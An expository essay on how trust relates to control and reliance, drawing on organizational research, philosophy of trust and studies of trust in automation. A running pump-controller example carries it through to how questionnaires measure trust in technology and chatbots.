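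Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so it does not cover the operator unless she sees the controller that way. Anyone who applies the 1995 definition to a machine has to drop or reinterpret this condition. Lee and See devote part of their review to the difficulties of applying ideas about trust in people to automation.

### Trust in the trustee and trust in the arrangement

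Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone study delegation to autonomous systems, including software agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence). A user often delegates to an agent because it has knowledge or speed that she lacks. She therefore cannot dictate each of its steps, but she may not want to give up all control. *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) examines what she needs to rely on the agent.

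They answer by distinguishing strict trust from global trust. Strict trust is trust in the agent's own willingness and competence. Global trust is the overall trust a person needs before she relies on the agent's action, and strict trust is only one component of it. Control is opposed to strict trust, and to that extent they accept the view that where there is control there is no trust. But control can also make up for too little strict trust, so that global trust is enough for the person to rely on the agent.

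As an invented example, suppose the pump's controller lets the flow drift in one shift out of 200, and an operator who watches the gauge catches 19 out of 20 drifts before they do any harm. Harm then occurs in one shift out of 4,000. Her opinion of the controller has not changed, but she has good reason to be much more confident in the controller and gauge together.

She now has to trust the gauge as well. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that control requires new forms of trust, including trust in the control itself and in whoever carries it out. If the gauge sticks at a normal reading, the risk returns to one shift in 200 without her knowing. A gauge that uses the same sensor as the controller would not reveal a fault in that sensor, because both would show a normal flow.

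Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish two functions of control. Influencing control aims to prevent violations and mistakes, as when an employee follows the rules because he knows about the camera. Safety or correction control aims to prevent damage after a mistake, as when a supervisor sees the wrong parcel on the screen and stops it before it leaves the building. McKnight and Chervany define control as influence, so their definition fits the first function better. Watching a gauge serves only the second, since the controller works the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

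According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, influencing control can even increase strict trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. McKnight and Chervany would count willingness produced by a camera as control, so the disagreement about willingness is mainly about words. Their reply is weaker where monitoring makes someone more effective, since a trainee who improves because a supervisor watches and corrects her work keeps the skill after the supervisor leaves.

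A similar division appears in research on alliances between firms, where each partner can exploit the other. Das and Teng (1998), in *Between trust and control*, argue that a firm needs adequate confidence that its partner will cooperate, and they treat trust and control as two sources of that confidence. A firm with little trust in its partner can still go ahead with the alliance if it has enough control. Their "confidence" plays much the same part as Castelfranchi and Falcone's global trust, but they use "trust" for only one of its sources.

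Das and Teng treat the two sources as connected. According to Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, Das and Teng hold that controls need some trust to work, because a firm that distrusts its partner will question the partner's motives for imposing them. This problem does not arise between an operator and a pump controller, because the machine cannot object to her checks.

### What studies of organizations have found

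If control replaces trust, people who trust each other should monitor each other less. Costa found this pattern among members of work teams in a 2003 study. However, Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema reviewed the wider research and found no consistent evidence that trust and formal control substitute for each other. In another 2003 study, subordinates trusted their managers more where the managers monitored more.

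These two results need not conflict, because they concern different people's trust. Costa's team members monitored colleagues whom they trusted or distrusted, while the subordinates reported how they felt about someone who monitored them. Ferrin and colleagues, whose theory Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema summarize, argue that a person's own trust and her own monitoring substitute for each other, while being monitored by someone else can raise or lower her trust. Only the relationship between a person's own trust and her own monitoring applies to an operator and a pump controller.

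The kind of control also seems to matter. In a later paper, Das and Teng proposed that formal control undermines trust by taking away people's freedom to decide what works best, while social control, which works through shared goals and norms, supports it. Şengün and Wasti confirmed both proposals in a study of Turkish pharmacies and the drug warehouses that supply them. *Untangling the trust-control nexus*, a study of buyers and their foreign suppliers, reports that controls based on norms can build trust at the start of a relationship and that controls on output take time to reach their full effect. Telling suppliers how to work, known as process control, had adverse effects.

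Lumineau and colleagues describe a case where strict control and trust have lasted together. Magnum Photos, a cooperative owned by its photographers, screens new members for shared values, defines their copyrights clearly and limits their autonomy. These controls help members trust the cooperative with their pictures, and it has survived for more than 75 years. One successful organization cannot show how often this works, and Lumineau and colleagues still regard the question of when control supports, undermines or replaces trust as the field's core challenge.

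Studies like these can only test whether control replaces trust if they measure trust separately from control. If a researcher counts people as trusting only when they don't monitor, she will find that trusting people monitor less, whatever the facts are. The same problem would affect an experiment on how often operators check a machine they trust.

### An operator who checks the gauge every minute

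Suppose an operator leaves the pump on automatic for her whole eight-hour shift and checks its flow gauge every minute. She relies on the controller, in the experimenters' sense, the entire time.

On McKnight and Chervany's account, the operator has no trusting intention if the gauge is what reassures her, just as the supervisor has none if he relies on the camera. But by their own definition, looking at a gauge is not control, because it does not influence the controller. The gauge matters because she can act on what she sees, by adjusting the target or switching to manual. Everyone who supervises automation has some power of this kind. If merely having it ruled out trust, as Riker's remark suggests, nobody could trust a machine they could overrule. McKnight and Chervany's argument is more plausible if it rules out trust only for operators who count on using that power.

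Under Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, without the condition about volition, she trusts the controller if she would leave the pump on automatic even when she could not see the gauge. She might, because she may be checking the gauge only to fill in a log that the plant requires. If she would switch to manual as soon as the gauge went blank, she is not willing to be vulnerable to the controller.

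How vulnerable she is when she checks every minute depends on how quickly a drop in flow can spoil something. If it takes an hour, she has almost nothing to fear from the controller. If it takes ten seconds, the harm can be done between two checks, so she still depends heavily on the controller.

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, the operator can have little strict trust in the controller and still have enough global trust to leave it on. This describes her well if she is checking out of doubt. Their account also allows her strict trust to grow, because every normal reading is evidence about the controller. A supervisor learns less from a camera, since an employee who behaves well on camera may behave differently off it. The operator doesn't have this problem if she leaves the settings alone, but if she keeps correcting the flow, she will not find out how well the controller would have done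 without her.

### Degrees of trust and separate functions

McKnight and Chervany treat each of their constructs as a matter of degree, which reduces the conflict. They can say that the operator has a weak trusting intention instead of none, and that it would be stronger if she needed the gauge less. But how often she checks the gauge is a poor measure of that strength. An operator with the gauge in front of her will probably check it more often than one who has to walk across the plant, even if they think equally well of the controller. Operators also have reason to check more often when the product is costly or the process moves fast. And treating trust as a matter of degree doesn't settle which definition to use, because Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition allows a person to trust fully while monitoring constantly.

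Separating the controller's functions helps more. McKnight and Chervany write that people learn over time in which areas they can depend on someone. An operator may trust the controller to hold a steady flow in normal conditions but not to cope with a blocked inlet. If she is watching for blockages, her checks don't show that she distrusts it in normal conditions. Similarly, a shop manager who puts a camera over the till may trust an employee completely with customers but less with cash.

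This does not help when the operator relies on the controller for the function she is checking. If she doubts that it can hold a steady flow even in normal conditions, and leaves it on only because she can see the gauge, she is willing to depend on the controller and gauge together but not on the controller alone. An experimenter could test this by asking her to rate her trust in the controller and, separately, her confidence that the flow will stay on target. If only the second rating fell when the gauge broke, the gauge had been supporting her confidence in the arrangement without changing her trust in the controller.

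## Two ways of separating trust from reliance

Philosophers and psychologists both separate trust from reliance, but in different ways. Philosophers ask what distinguishes people who trust someone from people who merely rely on him. Psychologists separate an operator's opinion of a machine, which they call trust, from her use of it, which they call reliance. An operator who thinks well of her pump controller therefore trusts it by psychologists' usual standards, but not by those of most philosophers, who hold that people can trust only other agents.

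"Reliance" also has two meanings. Experimenters mean by it using a machine or following its output. Many philosophers follow Richard Holton, for whom relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do what one needs. A hotel guest who sleeps soundly because the building has a fire alarm relies on the alarm in Holton's sense, although she never touches it. An operator who leaves a pump on automatic but keeps her hand on the switch, expecting trouble, relies on its controller only in the experimenters' sense. Reliance in Holton's sense, or "counting on" something, does not require believing that it will do what one needs, since a climber may count on a worn rope because there is no other way down.

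### What trust adds to counting on someone

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), noticed that people often keep relying on others after they have stopped trusting them. Suppose someone has poisoned food at the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy their food there, and they may rely on new security guards to frighten the poisoner off. But they are no longer confident that the people around them mean them no harm. Baier concludes that to trust someone is to depend on his goodwill, rather than on his habits, his fear or his interest in profit. The person who trusts him accepts that he could harm her but does not expect him to.

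Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbors used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because he was not being punctual for their sake.

Goodwill alone does not make someone trustworthy. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but nobody entrusted the walls to him. Baier therefore treats trust as a relation with three terms, in which one person trusts another with some particular thing and usually leaves him some discretion over how to look after it.

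In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by the trustor's stance. He describes a drama class in which a blindfolded student lets herself fall and the others are supposed to catch her. She can trust them without believing that they will. She trusts them if she relies on them and is ready to feel betrayed if they drop her and grateful if they catch her. People take this stance toward other people. Someone whose alarm clock fails may be annoyed but has no reason to feel betrayed.

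In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment and reliance, without mentioning motives or feelings. One person trusts another to do something if he believes that she is committed to doing it and he relies on her to do it. He distrusts her if he believes that she is committed but does not rely on her. A commitment can be unspoken, and it can come with a job.

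Nobody thinks a shelf has a commitment to hold books, so people merely rely on it. Hawley also describes two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert. Neither has promised the other anything, even tacitly, so neither can trust or distrust the other to let him live, however sure he is of what will happen. For the same reason, on Hawley's definition, an operator can neither trust nor distrust a pump controller, whether it is sound or faulty.

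Baier and Hawley also disagree about trust between people. Under Hawley's definition, a patient can trust her surgeon without caring whether he works for love or money, because he has taken on a commitment to operate properly. Under Baier's account, if she depends only on his professional pride, she is relying on him without trusting him.

All three philosophers connect trust with failures in which the trustee wrongs the trustor as well as inconveniencing her. Later writers often treat these failures simply as betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that Baier claimed only that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". A friend who forgets to post a letter lets someone down, but few people would call that betrayal.

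### The argument that people can only rely on machines

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies these ideas to artificial intelligence. He was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organizations behind it. His argument has six steps:

1. To trust another party to do something is to be confident that they will do it, to think them competent and to be vulnerable to what they do. The trustor must also be open to betrayal, and must expect the other party to act out of goodwill or because they ought to.
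2. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. A passenger can be confident that a self-driving car will arrive, think that it drives well and be hurt if she is wrong.
3. AI cannot betray anyone, because only full moral agents can.
4. AI cannot act out of goodwill, because it feels nothing. It does not matter to the AI that someone is counting on it.
5. AI cannot act from a duty to the trustor, because it is not a proper target of blame. The people who build and use it are responsible for what it does.
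6. Without betrayal and motive, all that remains is a prediction that the AI will perform, and acting on a prediction is reliance.

Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He applies the argument only to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. Extending it to more general systems would take further argument, but the parts of it about feeling and blame do not depend on how many tasks a system can do.

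The last step is the easiest to dispute, because some theorists hold that trust is nothing more than well-founded prediction. Ryan replies with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his conduct, so a theory based on prediction implies that they can trust him, which seems wrong. The example shows that "trust" often means more than prediction, but not that it always does, so a psychologist can reply that she uses the word more broadly.

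Ryan's division into theories of prediction, goodwill and duty also leaves out some positions. Russell Hardin, for instance, treats trust as a judgment about the other person's motives, namely that he counts the trustor's interests among his own. A pump controller has no interests, so it can't meet this condition either, and Ryan's conclusion still holds.

The claim about betrayal may also be too simple. Ryan discusses a thought experiment by Herman Tavani in which the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car refuses to drive through a red light, even though Tavani's wife needs to get to the hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to call this betrayal because the robot's programming left it no choice. His reaction falls between disappointment and betrayal. Ryan calls it misplaced trust, because a person can have such a feeling about something that does not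 merit the feeling.

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Ryan but defines betrayal more strictly, as requiring both self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot can therefore disappoint people, by breaking down or by being less capable than they thought, but cannot betray them. This definition is too strict. Baier's definition of trust covers a lack of goodwill as well as ill will, and the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that the betrayer's indifference is what makes betrayal insulting. A friend who gives away a secret because he has forgotten that it matters can betray someone without intending any harm.

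*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) argues that to trust or distrust something is one way of treating it as a person. The paper takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but argues that people who defend a system's safety must be consistent about whether they treat it as one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be safe partly because it is not an agent, and they also want it to be honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty consists in giving others reasons for trust, so a mere tool cannot be honest or dishonest, and Bengio and colleagues should speak of its reliability, as they would for a calculator. Anthropic discusses its model Claude much as if it were a person, so it can consistently ask Claude to be honest, whether or not it is right about Claude.

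This version does not depend on a claim about what machines lack, but it assumes that trust is an attitude toward persons, an assumption that defenders of trust in machines reject.

### Trust in engineers, functions and ropes

Some philosophers accept that machines cannot be trusted and interpret ordinary talk about trusting them as talk about trusting the people behind them. Pitt (2010), in *It's not about technology*, argues that whether we can trust technology comes down to whether we can trust particular people to do particular things. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats trust in an AI tool as a metaphor for trust in the people who design or use it. Ryan also allows this kind of trust. He says that a buyer on eBay relies on the website to work and trusts the company to deal with fraud.

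This reply keeps responsibility with people, which matters to Ryan because a company might otherwise blame its product. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports a related suspicion that talk of "trustworthy AI" is a way to win customers.

However, the reply doesn't fully explain what operators mean. Suppose a plant has two identical controllers, built by the same maker and maintained by the same crew, and one has recently let the flow drop for reasons nobody can find. The operator may think as well of the engineers and the crew as before, but she will watch that controller more closely because her attitude toward the machine itself has changed.

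Others look for something in the machine that can serve as a commitment. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) sets out Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's theory that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfill one's obligations. On this theory, a machine's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions, and others from a history of success, as when a type of controller stays in use because it has kept flows steady. An AI system with strong dispositions to fulfill both kinds of function would be maximally trustworthy. Goodwill can add to trustworthiness, but it is not necessary.

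Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have commitments or obligations at all. The answer depends largely on what "ought" means. Engineers say that a controller ought to hold the flow on target, and mean that it is defective if it doesn't. When people say that a friend ought to keep her promise, they also mean that she deserves blame if she breaks it. Simion and Kelp can explain the first sense of "ought" without treating the machine as a person. Philosophers who think trust requires the possibility of blame will still say that this account describes reliability rather than trust.

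Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, denies more directly that only agents can be trusted. He argues that there is another kind of trust, in which a person stops asking whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts his online calendar follows it without checking. Nguyen thinks a failure can feel like a betrayal because people treat such things as extensions of their own powers.

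He distinguishes trust from reliance even for objects. A climber who lowers herself on a rope while dreading that it will snap relies on the rope without trusting it, while another climber may both rely on the rope and trust it. Ryan cannmake this distinction, because he describes both climbers as relying on the rope and neither as trusting it.

But the unquestioning attitude is an awkward ideal for an operator supervising a controller, because part of her job is to ask whether the controller works, at least for the functions she is supposed to watch. She may still trust it in Nguyen's sense if she checks the gauge only to fill in a log, but not if she checks because she wonders what she will find, even if she thinks the controller is very good.

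### An attitude and an act

Psychologists who study automation mostly ask why operators use a machine or leave it alone, rather than how much trust it deserves. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They treat reliance as a behavior, which trust "guides, but does not completely determine."

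They place trust between beliefs and intentions in Ajzen and Fishbein's chain. Earlier definitions placed it elsewhere. The psychologist Julian Rotter defined trust as an expectancy that others will keep their word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, and some researchers defined it as the state of vulnerability itself, which a person enters by acting.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and put it after beliefs because an attitude is an evaluation of what a person believes. Two operators may agree that a controller lets the flow drift once a month but disagree about whether this is acceptable. Lee and See put trust before intentions because the same degree of trust can lead to different plans, and because lack of time, a heavy workload or the effort of switching can keep an operator from acting as her trust would suggest.

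The wording of the definition does not quite fit this scheme. An attitude "that" an agent will help has the form of a belief, since it could turn out to be false, whereas an evaluation, such as finding a monthly drift acceptable, cannot be false in that way. One researcher could ask operators whether the controller would help them, another could ask how they felt about using it, and both could say that they were following Lee and See.

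The order of the chain also conflicts with the view of the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, whom *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* quotes. He thinks that when a person relies on someone, her attitude comes from her beliefs about him, but when she trusts him, her attitude may lead her to new beliefs. For example, her trust in a friend may lead her to believe him when he says he did not take the money. Lee and See's trust is built on beliefs about the trustee, so Hertzberg would classify it as reliance.

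### How well trust fits the machine

Treating trust as an attitude makes it possible to ask whether an operator trusts a machine too much or too little. Lee and See define calibration as the match between the operator's trust and the machine's capabilities, and resolution as how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity is how far it distinguishes between the machine's functions or modes, and temporal specificity is how closely it follows changes in capability over time.

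Suppose three controllers hold the flow on target in 95, 80 and 65 shifts out of 100, and an operator estimates these figures at 82, 80 and 78. Her average estimate is correct, but her resolution is poor, because a 30-point difference in capability becomes a 4-point difference in her estimates. As a result, she overestimates the worst controller by 13 points and underestimates the best by the same amount.

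Suppose one controller works well in normal conditions but fails whenever the supply pressure drops. An operator with high functional specificity trusts it in normal conditions but doubts its response to low pressure. If she also has high temporal specificity, she trusts the controller less this morning, when the pressure is falling, and more again in the afternoon. Her average trust over the week would not show either change.

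The example works because the operator estimates the same quantity that the plant can count. Ratings of trust are harder to interpret. A rating of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't necessarily mean that her trust is well calibrated for a controller that succeeds in 80% of shifts. The right level of trust also depends on how serious a failure would be.

Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. This use of "distrust" is unusual, because it applies to an operator who thinks an excellent controller is merely good but not to one who expects a terrible controller to fail. Hawley would say that neither operator distrusts their controller.

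*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) compares calibrated trust with what philosophers call justified trust, and notes that each can occur without the other. A new operator who trusts a controller because she likes the color of its casing may happen to trust it as much as its reliability warrants, in which case her trust is well calibrated but unjustified. If another operator relies on a year of faultless records, but a sensor cracked overnight, her trust is justified but, for the moment, too high.

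### Performance, process and purpose

Operators can base their trust on different kinds of information. Lee and See sort it under three headings.

| Basis | Question it answers | Example for a pump controller | Counterpart in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does the machine do? | It has held the flow steady for a month | Ability |
| Process | How does it work? | Its method of adjusting the pump suits this liquid | Integrity |
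| Purpose | Why did someone build it? | Its designers meant it for this kind of job | Benevolence |

The column for people follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's division of trustworthiness. The machine has counterparts to honesty and benevolence, the two qualities on McKnight and Chervany's list that are hard to apply to a controller. But the counterparts are loose, since a method that suits the liquid is sound, which is different from being honest.

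A machine's benevolence is mainly a fact about people, since a controller's purpose is what its designers wanted it to do. Lee and See say that operators will often credit a machine with a purpose only if someone has told them what the designers intended. This is close to the view of the philosophers who trace trust in machines back to engineers, but Lee and See treat the engineers' intentions as one basis for trusting the machine, not as what people are really trusting.

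Performance and process are also hard to separate. A controller that behaves the same way every day gives evidence about both. Lee and See count reliability and predictability as performance in their text, but they put predictability and consistency under process when they classify earlier studies.

People reason from one basis of trust to another. An operator who has watched a controller for a month may infer how it works, and one who knows how it works may predict its performance. Lee and See report that trust resting on several bases tends to be stable, while trust resting on only one is fragile. If an operator knows only that a controller has never failed, the first failure removes her only reason for trusting it. If she also understands how it works, she may see that a blocked inlet caused the failure and that the controller will work again once someone clears the inlet.

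Trust may also shift from one basis to another over time. In a 1985 study of close relationships, John Rempel and colleagues argued that people first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in them. Shoshana Zuboff observed a similar sequence among workers adapting to new technology, who moved from trial and error to understanding and then to faith.

### Warranted trust

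Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg tried to bring the two traditions together in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They combine the vulnerability in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition with what they call a contract, an idea close to Hawley's commitment. A contract is something a user expects a model to maintain, such as a given level of accuracy or the privacy of her data. She trusts the model to maintain a contract if she thinks it can and accepts vulnerability to what it does, which requires her to see some risk.

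On this account, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one imagines changing the model's ability to maintain the contract and asks whether the user's trust would change as a result. The trust of the operator who likes the color of the casing fails this test, because she would trust a worse controller in the same casing just as much. Trust can become warranted in two ways. A user may follow the model's reasoning and find it sound, which corresponds roughly to process, or she may learn how the model behaves, such as from tests, which corresponds to performance.

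The test is useful because experimenters can run it by making a machine worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. But a person can pass it and still be badly calibrated. For example, an operator's trust might rise and fall with the controller's capability but always stay 20 points too high. The controller's capability causes her trust, but that trust still leads her to use the controller when she should not.

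Jacovi and colleagues make clear what a user trusts a system to do, which is missing from both "I trust the AI" and a general rating. They do not settle the philosophers' question of whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. A model makes no promises, so its contract is an expectation that people have of it. Ryan would say that anyone who expects a model to maintain a contract is predicting what it will do, and so is relying on it rather than trusting it.

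### Four combinations of trust and reliance

If trust and reliance are separate, a person can have both, either one alone, or neither. *Public Trust* (2013) gives the example of a professor who may trust one colleague without finding her reliable, rely on another whom he finds untrustworthy, both trust and rely on his best friend, and neither trust nor rely on his dean.

Reliance without trust is the case that philosophers accept most readily. Baier's shoppers and the women who work for the sexist employer are examples. A disputed case is therapeutic trust, in which someone relies on a person despite doubts, hoping that this will encourage him to be trustworthy, as when a parent leaves a teenager in charge of the house. Victoria McGeer considers this an especially substantial kind of trust, although the parent does not believe that the teenager is trustworthy. Therapeutic trust has no counterpart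 for a pump controller, because leaving a controller on despite doubts does not make it work better.

Trust without reliance is a problem for Hawley's definition. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017) describes Ethel, who needs someone to water her plants. Alice promises to do it. Then Alistair, who is having a difficult time, also offers, and Ethel chooses him because it will get him out of the house. Ethel knows that Alice made a commitment and doesn't rely on her to meet it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts Alice, which is plainly wrong. Hawley might answer that Alice's commitment ended when Ethel turned down her offer, but then Ethel neither trusts nor distrusts Alice, which is also wrong.

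Tallant repairs the definition by letting trust include people whom one could rely on if necessary. The philosopher Kelsall removes reliance from the definition. He argues that to trust someone is to believe that she would keep her commitment if one relied on her. Actually relying on her with that belief is a further step, which he calls trusting reliance. In his example, a woman trusts two possible cat sitters equally and asks the one who lives on her street.

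Kelsall distinguishes a belief from an act, much as the psychologists distinguish an attitude from an act. His distinction bears on whether monitoring rules out trust. He describes a regulator that must apply the same rules to three organizations and imposes tight rules on all of them because one is untrustworthy. Kelsall thinks the regulator can still trust the other two, since its reasons for regulating them have nothing to do with their conduct.

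The same four combinations can arise among operators of a single pump. The table shows how three definitions classify them.

| Operator | Lee and See | Hawley | McKnight and Chervany's trusting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks well of the controller and leaves it on | Trust and reliance | Reliance only | Yes, if she chose freely, feels secure and runs some risk |
| Doubts the controller but leaves it on because a leak needs both her hands | Reliance without trust | Reliance only | No |
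| Thinks well of the controller but runs the pump by hand to keep in practice | Trust without reliance | Neither | No |
| Doubts the controller and runs the pump by hand | Neither | Neither | No |

Hawley's definition gives only two different verdicts because a controller has no commitments for anyone to believe in, so the operators' different opinions of the controller do not affect the result. If the controller were a human assistant, the operators' opinions would matter under her definition too, but she would still need a change like Tallant's to say that the third operator trusts the assistant.

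Trusting behavior, which McKnight and Chervany defined for dealings between people, applies at most to the first operator. Unlike trust as Lee and See define it, trusting behavior requires an operator to depend on the controller, so the third operator does not show it. McKnight and Chervany would also exclude the first operator if her sense of security came from her power to take over.

A researcher has to ask the operators what they think of the controller to tell the first from the second, or the third from the fourth, because a log of switch settings does not show the difference.

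## What questionnaires measure when people rate trust in technology

Researchers usually use questionnaires to find out what operators think of a machine. The answers could reflect any of the concepts that McKnight and Chervany separated, such as a belief about the machine or a willingness to depend on it. If people do not separate these concepts when they answer, the distinctions may exist only in scholars' definitions.

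Most questionnaires about trust consist of scales, which are groups of statements, called items, meant to measure the same thing. Respondents rate how much they agree with each item, and the researcher averages the ratings so that odd wording in any one item matters less.

### Sixteen measures for one website

McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002), in *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, divided the four constructs in the 2000 typology into 16 narrower ones and wrote scales to measure them. They split trusting beliefs, for example, into beliefs in a seller's competence, benevolence and integrity. Trusting intentions included a general willingness to depend on the seller and the respondent's estimates of how likely she was to follow its advice, give it personal information or buy from it.

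Participants answered about a hypothetical website that sold legal advice. Their answers did not reduce to a single dimension, which supports the typology's division of trust into several parts. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar also checked whether the constructs were related to each other, and to people's Web experience, personal innovativeness and the site's quality, as their theory predicted. This check, called a test of nomological validity, guards against a scale whose items correlate but measure something other than trust.

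The site was hypothetical, so nobody could lose money or private data to it, and the risk that McKnight and Chervany consider essential to trust was missing. The questions about buying also concerned an imaginary purchase, so the answers can't show which of the 16 constructs, if any, predicts what customers do.

### From sellers to software

The 2002 scales measure trust in a seller, which is a group of people. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, adapted them to software. In response to a paper which held that "people trust people, not technology," they wrote that a patient depends mainly on a brain surgeon's skill, because almost every surgeon means well. If competence is a reason to trust a surgeon, they argued, capability can be a reason to trust a program.

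They replaced each belief about people with a counterpart for technology. The items below are about Oracle Developer, a set of programming tools.

| Belief about a person | Belief about a technology | One of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Functionality | It "has the features required for my task" |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | It "provides competent online guidance" |
| Integrity | Reliability | It "functions the same way each time I use it" |

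The first pair is close, but benevolence and helpfulness are not. A benevolent person cares about someone's welfare. On this scale, a program is helpful if it has good help pages, and a program that secretly sold its users' data could have excellent ones. Lee and See's "purpose", which concerns what the designers intended, is a better counterpart to benevolence.

The reliability items also measure two different things. One describes the software as predictable, and another as "not going to fail me". An operator whose controller drops the flow every time the supply pressure falls should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Averaging her answers would hide the useful fact that the controller fails under a known condition.

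McKnight and colleagues gave the items to all 172 students in several sections of a systems development course and analyzed 148 complete sets of answers. At this stage they reported only each scale's consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r* with each other, alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). It approaches 1 as the items correlate more strongly or as more items are added. The eight scales had alphas from .91 to .97.

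Such high values show that the items are consistent, but they can also mean that the items are redundant. The four items for trusting intention had an alpha of .97, which implies an average correlation of about .89 between items. They were nearly the same question asked four times, with students rating whether they felt they could "depend on", "rely on", "fully rely on" and "count on" the software for important coursework.

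These items do not clearly measure an intention either. A student who agrees with "I feel I can depend on it" is giving an opinion of how dependable the software is, and one of the reliability items calls it "extremely dependable". The student could agree with both and still plan to use something else. Because the two scales share so much wording, their scores will correlate even if people who believe a program is reliable are no more willing to depend on it. The correlation would therefore be poor evidence for McKnight and Chervany's claim that trusting beliefs lead to trusting intention.

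McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) published the finished scales two years later in *Trust in a specific technology*. They tested whether items for the same construct agreed (convergent validity), whether different constructs could be distinguished (discriminant validity) and whether the constructs had the expected relations with other measures. Alpha cannot establish discriminant validity, because ten items drawn from two different scales would have an alpha of .95 if their average correlation were .65.

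### What factor analysis can show about meaning

Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether people's answers distinguish between constructs. The method looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations between all the items. Suppose operators rate their controllers on three items about steady flow and three about the manual. If items within each group correlate at .8 and items from different groups at only .3, two factors will fit the answers much better than one. Researchers can let the calculation find the groups (exploratory analysis) or specify them in advance and test how well they reproduce the correlations (confirmatory analysis).

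Finding two factors is evidence that people answer the two groups of items differently, but finding only one is weaker evidence that they see no difference. If every controller in the plant with a steady flow also happened to have a good manual, the six items would rise and fall together and form a single factor, even though operators know that a steady flow and a good manual are different things. The number of factors depends on which machines people rate as well as on how they think about them.

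Researchers also have to name the factors themselves. Items such as "dependable" and "consistent" will group together whether the researcher calls the factor trust, perceived quality or satisfaction. A factor can appear only if the questionnaire has items for it. If the items had left out McKnight and Chervany's felt security, no analysis of the answers could have shown that it mattered.

Two constructs can pass a common test of discriminant validity and still overlap heavily. The test, which McKnight and colleagues planned to use, compares how strongly a construct correlates with its own items and with other constructs. If each item correlates at .90 with its own construct, two constructs count as distinct when they correlate at less than .90. Constructs that correlate at .85 would pass, although they share 72% of their variation. A researcher would have trouble telling which one had influenced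 an operator's behavior.

Most of these analyses compare different people at a single point in time. They may show that operators who think a controller is reliable also tend to think it is capable, but they do not show whether one operator's opinions of its reliability and capability change together after a fault.

### Facebook, office software and chatbots

Many researchers were already using scales for trust in people to measure trust in machines by the time the technology scales appeared. Lacity, Schuetz and colleagues (2023), in *IT's a Matter of Trust*, reviewed 214 articles on trust from eight leading information systems journals. They counted 75 assessments of trust in a technology and 218 of trust in people or organizations, and found the terms and measures inconsistent. They also report that researchers had widely applied Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's criteria of ability, benevolence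 and integrity to technology.

In *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) tried to explain when human-like beliefs are appropriate and when system-like beliefs are. They hypothesized that people judge a technology by more human standards the more human it seems. To test this, they compared Facebook and a Microsoft office program on both sets of beliefs. Human-like beliefs had stronger effects for Facebook, and system-like beliefs had stronger effects for the office program, on outcomes such as how useful people found the technology and whether they meant to go on using it. In a second study, users' sense of social presence and of the opportunities for social contact distinguished the two technologies.

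A stronger effect does not establish that users think of Facebook as a kind of person. Lankton and McKnight had written in an earlier paper, *Do People Trust Facebook?* (2008), that people do not interact with Facebook "as a person or quasi-person". The name covers a website, the company that runs it and, loosely, the friends people meet there. The company and the friends can be benevolent or dishonest, so someone who rates Facebook's integrity may be thinking of its owners. An office program also has a company behind it, but its users have less reason to think about the company while they work.

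Chatbots are a harder case because users hold conversations with them. Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, surveyed 229 undergraduates about AI chatbots as study aids, measuring both sets of beliefs and four outcomes. They expected the human-like beliefs to have more influence on the outcomes. They estimated the effects with partial least squares structural equation modeling, which combines questionnaire items into scores and estimates how well some scores predict others.

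| Outcome | Stronger predictor |
|---|---|
| Trusting intention (willingness to depend on the chatbot) | Human-like beliefs |
| Intention to use the chatbot | System-like beliefs |
| Perceived usefulness | System-like beliefs |
| Enjoyment | About equal |

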